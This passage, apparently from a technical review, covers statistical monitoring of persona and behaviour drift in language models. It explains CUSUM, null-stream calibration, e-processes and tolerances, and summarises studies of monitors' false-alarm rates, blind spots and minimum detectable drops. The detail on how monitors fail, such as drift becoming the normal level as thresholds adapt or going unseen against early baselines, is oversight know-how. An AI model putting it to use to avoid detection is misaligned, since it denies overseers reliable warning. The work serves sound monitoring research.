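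In one example, the model had to identify an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common ending until the 34th token, where the text named Mia Sara. After that, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara.

Bigelow and colleagues counted an answer as having a change point if at least one change was more than nine times as probable as no change. They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but their formula gives the odds after seeing the data, which equal the Bayes factor only if change and no change were equally likely beforehand. With 30 questions per task, the share of answers with a change point ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of names, and was 7% for writing short stories.

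The study concerns changes within one answer, not persona drift over a conversation. It measured every token, using about a million tokens per answer, so it could locate changes to within a few words. A persona study with six checkpoints has far fewer measurements for locating a change.

### A running total for live conversations

In a live conversation, small falls at several checkpoints in a row may add up to good evidence even if none is significant alone. The *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of them:

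Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

Here xₜ is the fall from the starting score at checkpoint t, divided by its standard error. The *allowance*, k, is a small amount subtracted each time so that noise doesn't build up. The total never drops below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold, h. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, one conversation in the running example might look like this:

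| Checkpoint | Fall in points | Fall in standard errors (x) | x − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The total reaches only 2.1, so there is no alarm. It would reach 4 at the fifth checkpoint only if the falls averaged 1.3 standard errors, or 0.25 points, from the first checkpoint on.

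If the readings are independent and the starting level is known exactly, these settings give one false alarm about every 340 readings on average. They detect a lasting fall of one standard error after about eight readings, more than the running example has. Over 100 readings, about a quarter of stable conversations would set off an alarm.

An error in the starting score makes this much worse because it affects every reading. In about one conversation in six, the 20 starting answers average at least 0.13 points too high. The total then tends to grow by 0.2 or more at each checkpoint and reaches the threshold after about 20 readings, even if the persona is stable. Live monitoring therefore needs a precise reference score. The large fresh-context retest described earlier can provide one if the persona is supposed to be the same in a new chat as in a long one.

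An alarm also comes later than the change that caused it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) criticises existing monitoring methods for confusing the time of the alarm with the time of the change. With a CUSUM, the usual estimate of when the change began is the last time the total was zero. In the table that is checkpoint 2, so the fall would have begun between checkpoints 2 and 3.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which monitors groups of AI agents, uses a CUSUM that resets to zero after each alarm. It also adjusts the alarm threshold during monitoring so that, in the long run, a fixed share of readings trigger alarms. Adjusting the threshold this way would be risky for persona drift, because after a lasting shift the threshold would keep rising until alarms were rare again, and the shifted persona would be treated as normal.

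*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a learned version of the CUSUM to text as a model produces it, to detect when the model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, this method raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler method that scored each token separately. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method's delays cover only the cases it caught. Average delays can make a method look fast if it misses the difficult cases, so a persona study should also report how many real changes went undetected.

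### False alarms from repeated looks

Each extra check of a conversation adds another chance of a false alarm. In the running example, a fall or rise of 0.37 is significant at one checkpoint chosen in advance. If the researcher checks all five later checkpoints, about 18% of conversations without drift will reach that threshold at least once. Raising the threshold to 0.48 brings the rate back to 5%, but this correction works only for a fixed number of checks. Farran points out that a test designed for one check will eventually give a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it.

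Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitored a judge by having it re-score a fixed set of texts that people had already rated. One method, which Li describes as standard industry practice, ran a z-test at the 5% level after every new score to compare recent scores with the original ones. It gave a false alarm on 75% of streams without drift in a dataset of assistant replies, and on 67% in a dataset of summaries.

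When Li introduced a change partway through the 60 streams of assistant replies, the z-test raised an alarm in all of them, but 16 of the alarms came before the change. Judging by the streams without drift, roughly two thirds of the other 44 would have come anyway, so a detection rate means very little unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it.

A fixed threshold that ignores the amount of data can be even worse. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common methods on 30 simulated days of census data with no drift. One of them, the population stability index, sorts values into ten groups and measures how far each group's share has moved. At the usual threshold of 0.2, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records per day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records per day.

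The reason is that sampling noise keeps the average distance above zero even when nothing has changed. For this index, that average is about 9/n for n records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. At 50 records, noise alone nearly reaches the threshold for a single variable, and the method checked 14 variables. A persona monitor has the same fault if it raises an alarm at a fixed embedding distance regardless of how many answers it has averaged.

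Singh also reports that a stricter significance level for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms in three of the methods, but the paper's full tables list identical false-alarm counts with and without this correction at every sample size. The results for the population stability index do not depend on the correction.

### Setting the threshold on streams without drift

A *null stream* is a series of measurements known to contain no drift. The researcher runs the whole monitoring procedure on many null streams and chooses the threshold that only 5% of them ever cross. The streams have to be as long as the conversations to be monitored, because a longer stream has more chances to cross. If the monitor only needs to ignore ordinary sampling noise, the null streams can come from repeated answers from one unchanged context. If it should also ignore the effects of length, they should come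 from filler conversations.

This method makes few assumptions. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classical methods often calculate their thresholds by assuming that pre-change data follow a simple or known distribution, which is impractical for language model text.

Checking a threshold requires many null streams, however. If none of n streams sets off an alarm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 22% for 12 streams and 9.5% for 30. At the same confidence level, 59 streams without an alarm are needed to show that the rate is below 5%.

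*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) reports that several methods were hard to calibrate. These methods watch a prediction model's errors and raise an alarm when errors become more frequent. With its default settings, one of them, DDM, gave false alarms on 80% of stable streams. Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on null streams, and found none for DDM or a variant of it. Page–Hinkley, a method closely related to CUSUM, had one such setting, but with it the method missed every change in one of the test datasets.

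Even a successful calibration may not carry over to new streams. Oda also rebuilt a more recent monitor, WATCH, and found a threshold that gave no false alarms on the calibration streams, but two of five new null streams set it off. A threshold should therefore be checked on different streams from those used to set it, as was done in this study.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

An *e-process* keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the researcher looks and whenever monitoring stops. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, explain it as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes it again on each new observation. The terms are fair, so if nothing has changed, no strategy can increase the wealth on average. A large gain is therefore evidence of change. A result known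 as Ville's inequality makes this precise:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α, if nothing has changed) ≤ α

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. The guarantee covers the entire stream, so the test needs no correction for repeated checks.

In the running example, one possible bet is that the score has fallen by one standard error. This bet multiplies the wealth at each checkpoint by exp(x − 0.5), which averages 1 if x is pure noise. With the five readings from the CUSUM table, the wealth goes from 1 to 0.82, 0.30, 0.55, 0.82 and then 2.46, which is far below 20.

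The exponent, x − 0.5, is also what the CUSUM adds up, but the CUSUM returns to zero after a bad run, while the bettor has to win back earlier losses. If the persona drifts only after a long stable stretch, the bettor may have little wealth left and be slow to detect the drift. The CUSUM reacts faster in this case, but it will eventually give a false alarm on any endless stream.

In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), an e-process gave false positives in 4.2% of runs, even though the test could stop at whichever of up to 500 observations was most favourable. Farran's monitor, which also estimates when the change began, detected changes about as often as the best existing methods, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the data.

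The guarantee holds only if the terms of each bet depend only on earlier data and the reference level is correct. If the reference is a single noisy set of starting answers, the bets are no longer fair and the wealth can grow even without drift. The guarantee also covers only one period of monitoring. Oda points out that a researcher who restarts the monitor after every alarm has to divide the permitted error among the monitoring periods. To keep the total at 5%, the limits could be 3.0% for the first period, 0.76% for the second, 0.34% for the third, and so on.

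In Li's study, the e-process gave false alarms on 3% of streams without drift in both datasets. Page–Hinkley, calibrated on 60 streams without drift, gave false alarms on 8% and 3%. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, most average scores rose slightly, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The e-process detected this change in 97% of streams of assistant replies and 83% of streams of summaries, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley.

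Li mainly wanted to tell a change in the judge from a change in the product, and a persona monitor that relies on a judge has the same problem. The scores of the fixed texts can shift only if the judge changes, as with re-scored old answers, so Li ran one e-process on those scores and another on the scores of the product's new replies. If the fixed texts triggered an alarm before the new replies did, or soon after, the method attributed the change to the judge.

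This worked only when the check on the judge was fast enough. In one test, Li made the judge much harsher partway through. When the check used 200 fixed texts and the judge re-scored one for every five new replies, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 streams of assistant replies. When it used 50 texts and the judge re-scored one for every 20 replies, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60.

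### Ignoring changes too small to matter

A monitor that runs long enough will detect changes too small to matter. Richter and colleagues address this by adding a tolerance, ε. Their test sends the same prompts to an original model and a current one, and scores both replies for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier replies, sets the bets on the difference between the scores. The test divides each betting result by exp(ε), so the bets are profitable in the long run only if the two models differ by more than the tolerance.

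Without a tolerance, the test gave false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs that compared a model with itself. Using up to 2,000 samples, it also detected almost 80% of cases in which Richter and colleagues had removed a small part of Llama 3 8B's safety training.

They suggest setting the tolerance by measuring a difference that the user considers acceptable. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which was 0.0038. For translation, they used the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in the prompt, which was 0.0072. With the translation tolerance, the test still detected a much better translation model in nearly all runs after 100 samples.

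As the tolerance grew, the test stopped detecting the smaller changes, as intended. In two settings where the real difference was within the tolerance, it gave three false alarms in 24 runs. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would give three or more in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault. But the tolerance is also an estimate, and an estimate that is too low will produce extra alarms.

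In a persona study, the natural tolerance is the smallest change that matters. In the running example, the researcher would subtract 0.25 from each fall before betting on it. A real fall of 0.30 would then leave only 0.05 to bet on, so the monitor would take a very long time to detect it.

### When the stable conversations are not stable

Calibration fails if the null streams themselves contain a change. This happened in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), which examined whether monitors can give early warning that a model's reasoning is getting worse. The study measured the accuracy of answers, not persona, but the same difficulties would affect a persona monitor.

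Three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) each had 30 conversations of 100 turns. At every turn, the user reported events such as deliveries to a warehouse and asked about the current state. A program calculated the correct answer. In some conditions the questions became harder at set points, and the monitors were supposed to detect these changes. The conditions with constant difficulty were meant to serve as null streams.

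The models got about 60% of the answers right over turns 1 to 5 but only about 10% from turn 21 on, whether or not the questions became harder. In the easy conversations with constant difficulty, accuracy over the last 80 turns was between 10% and 14%, compared with between 82% and 86% when the model received a correct summary of the current state in place of the conversation history.

The conversations meant to define normal behaviour had therefore started to deteriorate in the first turns, before any monitor could learn a baseline. For accuracy, most monitoring set-ups had no threshold that kept false alarms at 5%. A persona monitor that learned its baseline from the first few hundred steps of a coding session would miss Claude Haiku 4.5's early shift in the same way.

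Warning signs other than accuracy did not help either. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, because the model kept reasoning the same way from the same wrong state. Consistent answers are equally weak evidence of a stable persona, since a model can settle firmly into a new character.

Şenol also tested the monitors on the conversations with correct summaries, where only the planned changes in difficulty remained. Rules developed on GPT-4o mini did not transfer to the other two models, Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes in Llama's conversations and 1 of 18 in Gemma's. A rule based on the logical coherence of the replies detected 11 changes for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations, respectively.

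Part of this was due to the monitor's design. It averaged over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this delay detected 14 of Llama's 18 changes and 15 of Gemma's. But its threshold, again set on GPT-4o mini, gave false alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 stable conversations.

### The smallest drop a monitor can detect

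One conversation gives even a well-designed monitor limited information. Şenol derives a limit for a monitor that averages right and wrong answers over the last W turns of m conversations, or n = mW answers in total. If accuracy is p₀ before a drop and p₁ after it, each answer has a standard deviation of σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) before and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) after.

To limit false alarms to 5%, the alarm threshold must lie 1.64 standard errors below the old accuracy, at p₀ − 1.64σ₀/√n. To detect the drop 80% of the time, the new accuracy must lie another 0.84 standard errors below that threshold. The drop must therefore be at least

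p₀ − p₁ ≥ (1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √(mW)

With an accuracy of 0.8 before the drop and a window of 20 turns, the limit is 0.24 for one conversation, 0.10 for six and 0.05 for 18. These limits apply only if the monitor checks once. If it checks at 67 turns and divides the 5% among those checks, the limits rise to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. They rise further if answers in neighbouring turns are correlated.

In simulations of the actual monitors, a monitor watching one 100-turn conversation detected a drop in accuracy within 33 turns at least 80% of the time only if the drop reached about 0.5. With six conversations, a drop of 0.2 was enough, and with 18, a drop of 0.1. The changes in difficulty had lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so a monitor that watched one conversation at a time had little chance of catching them.

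The same reasoning applies to persona scores. In the running example, the smallest fall from the start that one check of one conversation can reliably detect is about 0.47. Averaging over 18 conversations lowers this to about 0.16, after allowing for real differences between the conversations. But the average shows only that the model tends to drift at this point, not which conversations have drifted. Averaging also requires many conversations that reach the same point under similar conditions, so it suits a provider with many users better than a person watching one chat.

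Şenol tested the pooled monitor on only two combined null streams per model, and it raised a false alarm on one of Gemma's two. Even if it had raised none on two streams, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%.

### A trigger set at one standard deviation

The correction rule in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* was also a live monitor, since it compared each rating after turn 4 with the turn-4 rating. Its threshold was 4.31 points for the high-intensity persona and 4.36 for the moderate one. Leins and colleagues set these thresholds by calculating the standard deviation of the turn-4 ratings across 25 uncorrected conversations for each model, then averaging the results over the four models.

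If all of this spread were noise and the ratings were independent, chance alone would set off the trigger at 48% of checkpoints, as mentioned earlier. Over the five checkpoints where a correction was possible, 93% of stable conversations would receive at least one correction, with an average of 2.4 per conversation. These figures are calculated from those assumptions and are not findings of the study.

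The noise is probably smaller. To measure it, the researcher could copy a conversation early on, let the model continue it several times, and rate each continuation. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the trigger would go off by chance at 13% of checkpoints. With a threshold of 7.1 points, only 5% of stable conversations would set off a false alarm at any of the five checkpoints. That threshold would still catch a typical real change in this study, since the uncorrected ratings fell by about 8 points between the first two checkpoints alone.

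A false alarm does little harm if the correction it triggers is minor. In a follow-up, Leins and colleagues inserted prompts after all five checkpoints instead of three, without any trigger. With the full persona description, ratings fell by an average of 2.12 points per checkpoint, compared with 2.19 on the original schedule. The two averages come from separate runs, so the difference between them is imprecise, but the extra prompts clearly did not make the decline much worse. False alarms would matter more if each one ended the conversation or called in a human reviewer.
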